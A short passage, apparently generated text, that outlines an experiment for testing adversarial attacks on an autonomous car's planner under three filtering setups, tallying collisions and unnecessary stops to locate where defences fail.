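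A direct test would attack one planner in three versions: without a filter, with a filter that uses the planner's own list of objects, and with a filter that uses an independent sensor. The tester would search for a new attack on each version, let the car react over several seconds, and count collisions and needless stops separately. If the second version did no better than the first, the fault would probably lie in the shared list of objects. If the third prevented the collisions but stopped the car on clear roads, the attack would still cause harm.
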